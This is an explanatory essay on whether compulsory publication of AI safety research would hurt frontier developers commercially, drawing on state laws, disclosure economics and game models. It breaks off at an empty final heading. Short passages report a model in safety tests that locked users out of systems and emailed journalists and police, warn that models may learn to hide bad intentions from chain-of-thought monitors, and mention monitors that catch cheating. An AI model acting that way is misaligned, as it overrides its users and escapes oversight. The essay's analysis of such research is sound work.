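# Would compulsory publication of AI safety research put developers at a competitive disadvantage?

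## What AI developers publish about safety and what a mandate would add

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the highest capability available. They do capability research, which aims to make models more able, faster or cheaper, and safety research, which aims to find, measure or reduce the harm a model could do. They mostly decide for themselves how much of their safety research to release. A publication mandate would legally require them to make specified safety research public. Supporters want outside scientists, regulators and other developers to be able to check the work and use it. A common objection is that rivals would gain methods and insight they had not paid for, and that the most open company would lose most. The strength of this objection depends partly on how far a mandate would go beyond what companies already publish,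 by choice or under existing law.

### Safety research inside a developer

Testing is the most visible part of safety research. Before releasing a model, staff measure how often it refuses harmful requests and whether it could help somebody build a weapon or break into a network. These results apply to the model tested. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic reported detailed test scores and a large jump in hacking ability for its Mythos model in 2026, before releasing it.

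A training method can spread more widely. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers against a written list of principles, and is then trained to favour the better answers. Any company with its own model could try this method.

One way to monitor a model while it works is to have a second model read its chain of thought (the written reasoning it produces before its answer) and flag signs of cheating or sabotage. In 2025, OpenAI published a warning that training a model to keep bad intentions out of its reasoning may only teach it to hide them.

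Failure studies describe cases in which a model behaved badly. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 described tests in which the model had access to a command line, was told to take initiative, and saw evidence of serious wrongdoing by its user. It sometimes locked the user out of systems or sent mass emails to journalists and the police. Negative results are findings that a safety technique worked less well than hoped. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in March 2025 that sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for identifying concepts inside a model, were worse than a simpler method at detecting harmful requests, and the team shifted effort to other work.

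### What developers publish by choice

All of those examples are public, and the companies released all but the Mythos results by choice, before California's disclosure law took effect at the start of 2026. By the time of Mythos, that law required large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they released a new model. Developers mostly publish safety work as research papers, system cards (documents that accompany a model and describe its tests) and risk reports, in which a developer argues that a model's remaining dangers are tolerable. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, count twelve leading companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Anthropic's policy of April 2026 goes further than most by committing the company to public risk reports with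 few redactions and to fuller versions for outside reviewers.

Even so, developers have been inconsistent about what they publish and when. Google had promised the Biden White House that it would publish reports on all significant new public models, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published anything about the safety tests. OpenAI issued no system card for GPT-4.1. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, an opinion piece that criticised both companies, conceded that the White House promise may not have set a deadline. Such uncertainty makes it hard to tell whether a company has broken its promise, which is a common problem with voluntary commitments.

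The published documents also tend to leave out what a reader would need to check them. Vishwarupe and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a company that reports that its model refuses 94% of harmful prompts but withholds the prompts and the instructions given to the people who scored the answers. For tests of help with weapons, they write, developers almost never publish the test protocol or the reasoning behind the danger threshold. Outsiders could not reproduce the main safety claims even for Mythos Preview, which came with a technical report, a risk assessment and evaluations by outside bodies. The researchers' list of gaps comes from a position paper and rests on their judgement rather than a count of documents.

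Other reviewers have reached similar conclusions, though. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* finds that leading companies rarely test a model both with and without its safeguards, and that the results they report are often too vague to inform policy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), an expert report that the state's governor requested, found "systemic opacity in key areas" across the industry.

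### Work that never comes out

Readers can see when a published document omits a prompt set, but the evidence for projects that were never published is testimony. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work remained unpublished. In interviews that year, a former policy researcher at OpenAI said the publication process had grown more laborious over several years, above all for work that named a problem without offering a solution. Another former employee remembered the Superalignment team, a safety group that OpenAI has since disbanded, as mostly free to publish.

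A senior researcher at Anthropic said that staff could generally publish what they liked, and that teams weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of producing it. A colleague had said in late 2023 that company policy was to publish safety research even at a commercial cost, but that some of it was kept internal. Google DeepMind has embargoed some of its papers.

This evidence is thin because it comes from a handful of people, most of them anonymous and some describing teams that no longer exist. It supports the claim that the large developers have unpublished safety work, but it doesn't show what share of their safety work is unpublished or whether the unpublished part matters.

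Most unpublished safety research probably stays unpublished for mundane reasons. Writing up a result takes time that a researcher could spend on the next experiment. Much internal work is a small improvement to an existing tool, which no journal or conference would want. Some findings, such as a working jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards), would help attackers if the developer released them before a fix. Companies may also have commercial motives, such as fear of bad press or a wish to keep a safety technique as a selling point. Nobody outside the companies has measured how often these motives keep research unpublished.

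If companies leave safety research unpublished mainly for mundane reasons, a mandate would mostly make them spend staff time writing up work they had never got round to describing. That would be a burden, but a different one from revealing secrets to rivals. If commercial motives matter more than they appear to, the unpublished work is also the work rivals would gain most from seeing.

### What the law requires in late 2026

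California acted first, with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The governor signed it on 29 September 2025, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The act took effect at the start of 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the archived text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

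Such a developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, and must justify any material change to it within 30 days. With each new model, it must publish a transparency report that includes summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. It may redact trade secrets from these documents. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days and regularly send the office a summary, by default every three months, of the risks from models it uses internally. The public has no right to see the incident reports or these summaries. An earlier version of the bill would have made assessments of internally used models public, but amendments removed that duty, according to a bill analysis for the California Legislature.

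New York and Illinois have copied most of the duties in California's law. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The rewritten version repeats California's duties in nearly the same words (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). Illinois' SB 315 follows the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

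Illinois adds an annual audit by an independent third party, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call a significant step beyond the other two states. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the duties on frameworks and reports in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The developer must publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. The audit clause does not require anyone to publish the research behind the frameworks and reports.

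| State | Framework and model reports public? | Deadline for incident reports to the state | Independent audit | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes | 15 days | Not required | January 2026 |
| New York | Yes | 72 hours | Not required | January 2027 |
| Illinois | Yes | 72 hours | Yearly, redacted report public | January 2028 for framework and audit |

The nearest equivalent in the European Union is the Safety and Security chapter of the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter centres on reports about individual models. Measure 7.1, which Charnock and colleagues quote, requires these reports to describe how a model has been used, including to develop and evaluate other models. Charnock and colleagues note that neither the code nor SB 53 specifies what developers should disclose, or make public,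 about the models they run internally.

Congress had not passed a federal counterpart by the end of November 2026. A House bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would bar states from imposing their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In the Senate, Mark Warner and two other Democrats have introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) lists its main duties as risk testing, published safety plans, public reports on new models, whistleblower protection, outside review and incident reports. These duties follow the state template with more supervision, and they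 do not include publishing research. Democrats won both chambers in November, but Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, also say the shape of the effort is unclear.

None of the three state acts requires developers to publish safety research as such. California's legislators noted in their act's findings that companies conduct internal research on the effects of their technology, and that public trust would benefit from access to information. But the act's duties don't extend to publishing that research, and they cover only catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to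 more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

That leaves out much of the research in the earlier examples. Anthropic's finding about hacking ability would probably have to appear in a transparency report, at least in summary. The developer might briefly list Constitutional AI among its safeguards without explaining how to do it. A model that deceives its developer can count as a critical incident, but the definition excludes behaviour in a test designed to elicit it, and most failure studies consist of such tests. DeepMind would not have to publish its disappointing result with sparse autoencoders.

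### Four strengths of mandate

A publication mandate could require slightly more than these laws do or much more, and the competitive stakes depend on how much. Suppose a developer has built a monitor that reads a coding model's chain of thought and flags attempts to cheat. A mandate could apply to this work at any of four levels of strictness.

1. Results only. The developer publishes how often the monitor caught cheating, how often it raised a false alarm and which model it was watching. The design stays private. Existing state law comes closest to this, though it asks for summaries and only where catastrophic risk is at stake.
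2. Results and methods. The developer also explains how the monitor works, how staff trained it and what they counted as cheating. A capable rival could build something similar, but would have to do the engineering itself.
3. Full papers with code and data. The developer adds the code, the test prompts, the scoring rules and the data, so that an outsider can rerun the experiment. Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to make this the default for papers that claim a frontier model is safe, with confidential review where release would be dangerous.
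4. Total research transparency. Nearly all frontier research becomes public at once, algorithms included. The monitor comes out together with the training recipe for the model it watches.

A law that required developers to publish results, methods or full papers would have to define safety research, which is hard to separate from capability research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as a safety technique and later made chatbots good enough to sell. A requirement to publish all research, including capability research, would avoid this problem.

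## The case that publication hands an advantage to rivals

Suppose the developer in the earlier example spent a year and several million dollars on its monitor for catching cheating. If the law makes it publish the design, a competitor could build the same monitor in weeks and spend the money it saved on a more capable model. A company that takes safety seriously will usually have more safety research to publish, so a mandate would take the most from the companies its supporters most want to encourage. If the published research reveals failures in that company's models, customers might also leave for a competitor whose models fail just as often but which never looked for the failures. People who care about safety can make this case too, on the grounds that a careful company has little influence over the industry once it has fallen behind.

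### Four different losses

This objection combines four claims, and evidence for one of them often does little for the others.

Rivals could copy a published method. The publisher would then lose its lead, which is the time a rival would have needed to reach the same result on its own. That loss hurts commercially if the method makes a product better or cheaper, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did.

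Rivals could also infer what the publisher is building and what it has given up on. A paper about monitoring agents that work unattended for a week suggests that the company has such agents or expects to have them soon. Reports of failed approaches also help competitors. Once DeepMind had reported its poor results with sparse autoencoders, any other laboratory could drop that line of work before investing in it. Even a bare list of test results can reveal a company's plans or failures.

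Publishing research saves a rival money even if the rival could have done the same work itself. Two companies may both need to test whether their models would help somebody build a weapon. If one publishes its tests, the other can avoid much of the cost of designing its own and spend more on chips and staff. By this argument, the objection also applies to research that has no commercial value of its own.

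The remaining loss is from bad publicity, which can hurt a company even if rivals learn nothing from its research. If a company reports that its model deceived testers in 3% of trials, customers and journalists can repeat that figure, but they have no comparable figure for a competitor that publishes nothing. Redacting trade secrets would not help, because the damage comes from the reported failure. But the company suffers by comparison only while its competitors don't publish their own results.

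### How Google and OpenAI became more secretive

Companies have acted on these fears mostly by tightening their own publication rules, though xAI has also sued over a California law on disclosing training data.

In 2017 Google researchers published the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Google used it to improve its search engine, while OpenAI used it to build the GPT models. ChatGPT then took Google by surprise and led it to declare a "code red", as Márquez recounts in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. In early 2023 Google told its researchers that they could release AI papers only after the company had used the findings in its own products. It did so partly out of concern that its papers had helped OpenAI build ChatGPT, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, which relayed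 a Washington Post report.

OpenAI cut back on disclosure in the same year. Its technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, said it had been "wrong" to share its research so openly. Fox Business quotes him as arguing that nobody should give away a technology that will become extremely powerful. This differs from the commercial objection because it would apply even to a company with no competitors. It is also a weaker argument against publishing safety research, since Sutskever said OpenAI did share information with research institutions to help them develop safeguards.

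In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and made its internal review stricter. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Researchers now needed several approvals to publish. Three former scientists said the company was reluctant to release work that might help competitors or make Gemini, its main model, look weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4, according to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025).

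DeepMind refused to release some papers at all, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, and some researchers left because of the restrictions. One researcher still at the company told the newspaper, in a remark that Márquez repeats, that they could not imagine it releasing the Transformer paper today. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports DeepMind's reply that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to wider research. But in January 2026 Demis Hassabis, then its chief executive, told Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that commercial pressure prevented the company from sharing some work as openly as before, which he thought was a shame but understandable.

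All this is good evidence that companies fear copying and exposure. It is weaker evidence about safety research, because the embargo covered strategically valuable generative AI papers, most of which were presumably capability research. The month before the report, DeepMind's interpretability team had published its disappointing result with sparse autoencoders. The new rules evidently let some unflattering work through, although that paper showed a weakness in a research technique, not in Gemini.

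The withheld research closest to safety is also the hardest to explain as protection from rivals. DeepMind held back work that pointed out weaknesses in OpenAI's models as well as in its own, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. ITdaily adds that DeepMind sometimes blocked papers on vulnerabilities in other companies' systems so as not to seem hostile. A paper on a competitor's flaws ought to help the company that publishes it. DeepMind may have feared that OpenAI would respond by publishing flaws in DeepMind's models, but it had no obvious secret of its own to protect in these cases.

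Secrecy may also protect companies less than they hope. Albergotti writes that people at leading laboratories usually tell him it makes little difference to progress, because staff change employers so quickly that the research might as well be public. Nolan reports figures from the data company Zeki showing that, of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. If those people take what they know with them, publication only gets DeepMind's research to rivals some months sooner. But a departing engineer knows only part of what a full paper would explain, and a smaller rival may be unable to afford to hire one. Hassabis thinks that the retreat from open research has slowed the field, and if he is right, secrecy does hold rivals back.

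### Why some firms stay silent

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that firms will disclose what they know about their products without any law, if disclosure is free and buyers can verify it. The best firm discloses to set itself apart, then the next best has the same reason to do so, and so on down the line. Economists call this unravelling. It works because rational buyers assume the worst of any firm that stays silent, as Dranove and Jin (2010) explain in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*. On this account, fear of exposure cannot stop a whole industry from disclosing, because a developer that hid its failure rates would look as bad as the worst developer in the market.

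Suppose the quality of firms in a market runs evenly from 0 to 100. If a firm discloses its quality, buyers value it at that quality. If it stays silent, they value it at the average quality of all silent firms. If every firm were silent, that average would be 50, so every firm above 50 would gain by disclosing. The average of the remaining silent firms would then be 25, so those above 25 would disclose too. This would continue until only a firm at 0 was still silent, since it would gain nothing by disclosing.

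Now suppose that disclosure costs each firm 20, because rivals use what they learn. If all firms below some quality t stay silent, buyers value them at t/2. A firm of quality t that discloses ends up with t − 20. It is indifferent between the two when

t − 20 = t/2, which gives t = 40.

All firms below 40 therefore stay silent, and buyers value each of them at 20.

| Quality of the firm | Value if it discloses, after the cost of 20 | Value if it stays silent | What it does |
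|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10 | 20 | Stays silent |
| 30 | 10 | 20 | Stays silent |
| 40 | 20 | 20 | Indifferent |
| 60 | 40 | 20 | Discloses |
| 90 | 70 | 20 | Discloses |

The cut-off in this example is always twice the cost. At a cost of 5, only firms below 10 would not disclose, and at a cost of 50, no firm would gain by disclosing.

In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia added a fixed cost of this kind to the theory and found that the cut-off rises with the cost, as Richardson (2001) summarises in *Discretionary Disclosure*. A firm's loss when competitors use its information is usually called a proprietary cost. In *Essays on Disclosure*, Verrecchia (2001) works through a version in which firms have private news about future demand for their product. These firms also disclose less as the cost rises, and they disclose everything when it is zero.

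When disclosure has proprietary costs, outsiders can't treat silence as proof of the worst. A silent firm in the example might have a quality of 5 or 39. If costs differed from firm to firm, a firm of quality 70 that would lose 60 by disclosing might stay silent too. A developer with poor safety results can therefore hide among developers with real secrets, because copying, inference and saved research costs are also plausible reasons for its silence. Voluntary disclosure remains incomplete even though every buyer in the example reasons perfectly.

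Real buyers of AI models know less than that. Verrecchia describes a second obstacle to unravelling that exists even when disclosure is free. If buyers can't tell whether a firm has any information, a firm with bad news can pass for one with no news. Outsiders seldom know which safety studies a developer has run, so this probably matters a good deal in AI. Imprecise tests may add to the problem. In a 1990 model, Verrecchia found that firms disclose less when their information is less precise, because withholding it does them less harm. He cautions in his survey, however, that other models give the opposite result.

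The theory also explains delay. In Verrecchia's account, proprietary costs fade with time, so a firm may withhold information at first and release it later. DeepMind's embargo fits this well. For papers it delayed but did not block, the company apparently judged that most of the danger had passed after six months. If a delay cut the proprietary cost in the example from 20 to 5, the cut-off would fall from 40 to 10, and three-quarters of the silent firms would disclose.

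### What would count against a mandate

Proprietary costs explain why companies won't publish everything voluntarily. Supporters of a mandate can accept this, since gaps in voluntary disclosure are a common reason for proposing a law. Opponents therefore need to show that compulsory publication would do more harm than those gaps do.

The theory partly supports them. Where firms stay silent only because disclosure is costly, compulsory disclosure is excessive from society's point of view, a result that Dranove and Jin attribute to the economist Boyan Jovanovic. In the example, buyers already value the silent firms at 20, which is right on average. If a law forced those firms to disclose, buyers would value the better ones more and the worse ones less, but the total value would stay the same and each firm would have lost 20 by disclosing.

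That reasoning applies poorly to safety research. Much of what a developer loses by publishing a safety method is a gain to its rivals, whose models may become safer as a result, so the loss should not be counted as pure waste. The reasoning also covers only buyers and sellers, leaving out regulators and outside scientists, who could use the findings, and people who bear some of the danger without having bought the product.

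The case against a mandate is stronger if it would reduce the amount of research. When information is costly to gather, firms that must disclose it may gather less. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to publish all the findings. An AI developer might likewise stop looking for failures, or spend less on methods that it would have to share. The public would then lose knowledge that nobody else was going to produce. A company losing its lead to a rival matters little to the public by comparison, unless the company that falls behind was the more careful one.

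The risk of helping rivals does not rule out all legal pressure to disclose. In *No news is good news*, Marinovic and Varas (2016) model firms that risk lawsuits if they hide unfavourable information. They find that stricter law may be an efficient way to get information to investors, particularly when the information is proprietary. Their model is about news of a firm's value, so it gives more support to making developers report failures than to making them publish their methods.

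The strength of the objection also depends on what developers must publish. Rivals could copy a great deal from published code and data but little from published results, which would mainly expose the developer's faults. Redactions and embargoes would reduce the disadvantage in either case. The objection is weaker if every frontier developer must publish on the same terms, because each company would receive its rivals' research in return for its own and would no longer be alone in showing its faults. A company could still lose on balance if it did far more safety research than its rivals.

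## The case that one rule for all developers removes the disadvantage

Supporters of a mandate argue that publishing safety research puts a developer at a disadvantage only when its rivals don't publish theirs. If the same rule applied to every frontier developer, each company would share its own research and receive everyone else's.

Developers and politicians have both argued that a rule binding every developer removes the disadvantage. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed California's SB 53, it warned that without the law companies might face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. It said the law would create "a level playing field where disclosure is mandatory, not optional". A California State Senate press release made the same claim about turning the companies' voluntary commitments into law. But SB 53 only requires companies to publish frameworks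 and summaries, and the argument is harder to make for a law that requires them to publish methods or code.

### A dispute about how much rivals would gain

*Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, a post on an online forum, proposes that developers publish their best internal test scores and their reasons for thinking their systems safe. AGI here means an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every mental task. Developers would also give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models they use internally. The author used to oppose openness for fear that it would speed up a race, but now expects rivals to race about as hard as they can anyway.

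One participant in the discussion expected these measures to speed up rivals a great deal, because the disclosures would point them towards the right research and help them raise very large investments. Rivals could also train their own models on the outputs of the better one, a technique called distillation. Another participant agreed that this explained why no company would adopt the measures alone, but thought a rule imposed on everyone should be judged differently, by whether American companies spend more on safety when their American rivals are further behind. If they don't, the public loses little when a rule shortens the leader's lead.

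The objector was sympathetic to the idea that transparency would increase spending on safety, and thought the disagreement might depend on the size of the speed-up, which neither of them tried to estimate. They also disagreed about test scores and access to models, which would probably help a competitor more than a typical safety paper.

In *Career Update* (2025), the security researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote that he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic partly because getting papers approved had become so difficult. He argued that no single organisation could work out how to make AI safe, so researchers had to learn from one another. As he understood Anthropic's policy, the company kept its product and training work private but published safety research, because safety "shouldn't be a competitive advantage".

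Carlini was about to join the company he was praising, and he acknowledged that he had received some special treatment. His statement is also about how companies ought to compete. Some safety research does give a company an advantage, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did, and a company that publishes such work loses some of that advantage, whatever it believes about safety.

### A game with two developers

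A small model helps to show when an exchange would make up for that loss. Suppose that two developers each have one unpublished safety finding. Publishing a finding has three effects:

- It is worth s to each developer, including the publisher, because it lowers the risk of a disaster that would hurt them both.
- It costs the publisher k in business lost to the rival.
- It gives the rival g, the value of research it did not have to pay for.

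If neither publishes, both get 0. If both publish, each gets s from its own finding and s + g from the other's, and loses k, for a total of 2s + g − k. If only one publishes, it gets s − k and the other gets s + g.

Let s = 2, k = 5 and g = 4. Each pair in the table gives developer A's payoff, then developer B's.

| | B publishes | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A publishes | 3, 3 | −3, 6 |
| A withholds | 6, −3 | 0, 0 |

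Withholding is better for A by 3 whatever B does. If B publishes, A gets 6 by withholding and 3 by publishing. If B withholds, A gets 0 by withholding and −3 by publishing. The difference is always k − s, so a developer that cares only about its own payoff will withhold whenever k is greater than s. Since B reasons in the same way, both withhold and get 0, although each would get 3 if both published.

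Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, call this kind of situation a collective-action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each expects to do better by not cooperating. Here the problem arises when k is between s and 2s + g, that is, between 2 and 8.

If k is below 2, a developer will publish without a law, which may explain much of the safety research that companies already release. If k is above 8, a uniform rule makes both developers worse off. That could happen if each had a different safety feature that customers paid extra for. Once each developer had both features, they would have to compete on price, and customers would keep most of the benefit.

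The model can show whether a rule would put developers at a disadvantage, but not whether the rule is worthwhile, because its payoffs leave out the public's gains. A rule that leaves both developers poorer could still be good for the public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that companies may have too little incentive to invest in research that would reduce harm to other people.

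A rule's effect on each developer also depends on which of them were already publishing. If A already publishes and B does not, a uniform rule raises A's payoff from −3 to 3 and lowers B's from 6 to 3. An open company therefore has a commercial reason to support a mandate and a secretive one has a reason to oppose it, even if both care equally about safety. Anthropic said that SB 53 would formalise practices it already followed, so it had less to lose from the law than a company that had published nothing.

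### Why the developers might not manage it themselves

If both developers gain from an exchange, they might be able to arrange one without a law. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, list five conditions that make cooperation more likely: each company trusts the others to cooperate, all gain a lot if they do, a company loses little if it cooperates alone, it gains little by exploiting the others, and all do badly if nobody cooperates.

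Trust alone does not solve the problem in this example, because A gets 3 more by withholding even if it is certain that B will publish. A law can make both developers publish by adding an expected penalty above 3. If the regulator found only one withheld study in ten, the fine would have to be above 30, and withheld research may well be that hard to detect.

Repeated dealings may help more. Suppose the developers produce new findings every year and each threatens to stop publishing for good if the other withholds. A developer that withholds gains 3 this year and then loses 3 in every later year. It will keep publishing as long as it values each year's payoff at least half as much as the previous year's. This requirement is fairly modest, but the threat works only if developers can tell when a rival is withholding findings. A company that expected to win the race outright in the next year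 or two would also care less about the threat.

Antitrust law is another obstacle to voluntary coordination. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports that companies worry regulators could treat cooperation between competitors as collusion, and cites Anthropic's request for guidance on what safety coordination the law permits. A publication mandate would avoid this problem because each company would be obeying a statute and would not need an agreement with its rivals.

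The developers may need less pressure if they think disaster is close. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses a game in which two profit-maximising firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. In that game, a firm can pause on its own and benefit from its rival's incentive to avoid disaster. In the publication game, greater danger would raise s, and both developers would publish voluntarily if s rose from 2 to more than 5.

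But s is easy to overestimate. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models competing AI labs and includes a case in which safety work becomes more productive. The risk of catastrophe falls, but the labs respond by raising the share of their resources that goes to research from 50% to 61%, which cancels part of the safety gain. If published safety findings had a similar effect, s might be 1 instead of 2, and each developer's gain from the rule would fall from 3 to 1. If s fell to 0.5, developers would no longer gain from the rule.

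### A leader and a follower

So far the two developers have been identical. Now suppose that one leads in safety research. The leader has valuable methods to lose and little to learn, so it has k = 8 and g = 1. The follower is in the opposite position, with k = 1 and g = 8. Each finding is still worth s = 2 to both of them through lower risk.

| | Neither publishes | Only the follower publishes | Both publish |
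|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Follower | 0 | 1 | 11 |

A uniform rule gives the leader 4 + 1 − 8 = −3 and the follower 4 + 8 − 1 = 11. Together they gain 8, more than the 6 that two identical developers gain, but the leader is worse off. The rule affects companies very differently depending on how much research they have to publish. Here it works partly as a transfer from the company that did more safety research to the one that did less.

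The follower could compensate the leader. Any payment between 3 and 11 would leave both better off than if neither published. But the follower would publish even without a mandate, because publishing costs it 1 and gives it a safety benefit of 2. The leader would then gain 3 at no cost. To leave both better off than without a mandate, the payment would therefore have to be between 6 and 10.

Askell and colleagues argue that, in general, companies are more likely to cooperate if they can bargain over how to divide the gains. American pesticide law has a scheme of this kind, in which companies pay to rely on a rival's safety data. The main difficulty is setting the price, because nobody outside the leading company knows its k, and a company that expects compensation has an incentive to exaggerate it.

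The leader's loss depends on two assumptions that may not hold. One is that it stays the leader. If the two companies expected to trade places regularly, each would get −3 in some years and 11 in others. Each would average 4 and might accept the rule without compensation. Trading places seems more plausible for companies of similar size than for a large laboratory and a small one.

The model also assumes that the leader's finding does no more for safety than the follower's. But the company with the weaker safety programme may be more likely to cause a disaster, and it would receive the better method. If the leader's finding were worth 6 to each company through lower risk, the leader would get 6 + 2 + 1 − 8 = 1 under the rule. It would break even if the finding were worth 5. Without a law, the leader would not publish, because it would still lose 8 by doing so. A careful company could therefore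 want a mandate in this case, even though it has the most to disclose.

The objector in the forum discussion had the opposite concern, that information should perhaps flow from reckless companies to careful ones and not the other way. This makes sense for research that helps a company build more powerful models. But reckless companies have the greatest need for research that only makes models safer, so the objection is strongest for safety methods that also make models more powerful.

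### A competitor that reads but does not publish

The rule may also fail to cover every competitor. In the earlier example, two identical developers each gain 3 under the rule. Now a third developer can read everything they publish but publishes nothing itself. If its use of their research costs each of them a further x in lost business, each gains 3 − x, so the rule leaves them better off only if x is below 3.

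If the outsider values the findings as the others do, it gets 2 + 4 from each of the two complying companies, or 12 in total. Economists call this free-riding, which means benefiting from something without contributing to it. The outsider's gain also gives the complying companies a reason to leave. Askell and colleagues note that AI companies can generally relocate easily, so stricter rules in one country could lead countries to compete to attract them.

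How much a developer outside the rule gains from published research depends on what it could have learned anyway. It may already have obtained the research by hiring staff or spying. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* argues that people exaggerate this drawback of openness, because foreign adversaries such as the Chinese government will very likely know what is going on anyway. It adds that the arguments in a safety case, a document explaining why a system is safe to use, would not help them race faster. That claim is reasonable for a document written to persuade the public that a model is safe, but less convincing for working code, because a company that has heard about a method may still need months to build it.

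If the outsider does as much damage as the rival inside the rule, x is 5 and each complying developer ends up with −2. Having more developers inside the rule would help. Suppose that every developer's finding is new and useful to all the others, and that each competitor who reads a finding costs its publisher 5. With n complying developers and no outsider, each gets

2n + 4(n − 1) − 5(n − 1) = n + 1.

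One outsider reduces this by 5, so four complying developers would break even and five would each gain 1. The calculation overstates the rule's benefit, because laboratories studying the same problem will often find much the same thing. A second paper on a known weakness is worth less than the first, but it may still reveal something about the company that wrote it.

### Whether companies would still do the research

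All the calculations above assume the findings already exist. The case for an exchange has a more serious problem if a mandate leads companies to do less research.

Suppose a safety study costs a developer 4, and the finding is worth 6 to it if kept secret, perhaps because it makes a product more reliable. The developer then makes a profit of 2. If it has to publish, it gains s = 2 from lower shared risk and loses k = 5, so the finding is worth 6 + 2 − 5 = 3. That is less than the study costs, so the developer does not carry it out.

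This would be a loss. If the developer had done the study and published it, the finding would have been worth 3 to the developer and 6 to its rival, and the study would have cost 4, so the two companies together would have gained 5. They gain 2 under secrecy and nothing under the mandate.

A uniform rule can stop companies from withholding findings, but it does not stop them from leaving the research to others. Rivals have to publish whether or not a developer does any research of its own, so receiving their findings does not affect its decision about how much to do. A company could obey the law and still free-ride by running a small safety programme, publishing the little it found and reading everybody else's work.

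Some safety research would continue under the mandate, which in this example discourages only studies that would have earned a profit of less than k − s = 3 under secrecy. The study in the example would also go ahead if k were below 4, which an embargo or redaction might achieve, or if the rival, which could afford to pay up to 6, paid more than 1 for the finding. Sometimes the lost study would have been a duplicate, as when two companies would each have spent 4 to learn the same thing in secret.

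But companies can also move their money elsewhere. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), first-mover advantages distort research budgets because a company's investment in safety research depends on which kind of research secures a market advantage most cheaply. Suppose a developer could spend 4 units on a capability project worth 5, which it could keep secret, or on a safety finding worth 7.5. Without a publication mandate, it would choose the safety finding. If a mandate cut that finding's value to 4.5, the safety research would still be profitable, but the company would choose the capability project. A law that also required publication of capability research would remove this bias, but it would expose far more secrets.

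*Position* (2025) argues that frontier developers should have to release small "analog" models distilled from their large ones. It cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1962 point that companies invest too little in inventions because others can copy them, and infers that policies that spread knowledge move the economy closer to its potential. But because copying causes the underinvestment in Arrow's account, a rule that makes copying easier can reduce investment further.

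The proposal avoids this problem mainly by assuming that release requires only one extra training run. It also assumes that outside researchers will produce safety methods that the developer can use in its own large model. In the example, outside work worth more than 1 to the developer would make the study worthwhile again, but the developer might not be able to count on that work when it sets its budget.

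### What the economics of spillovers adds

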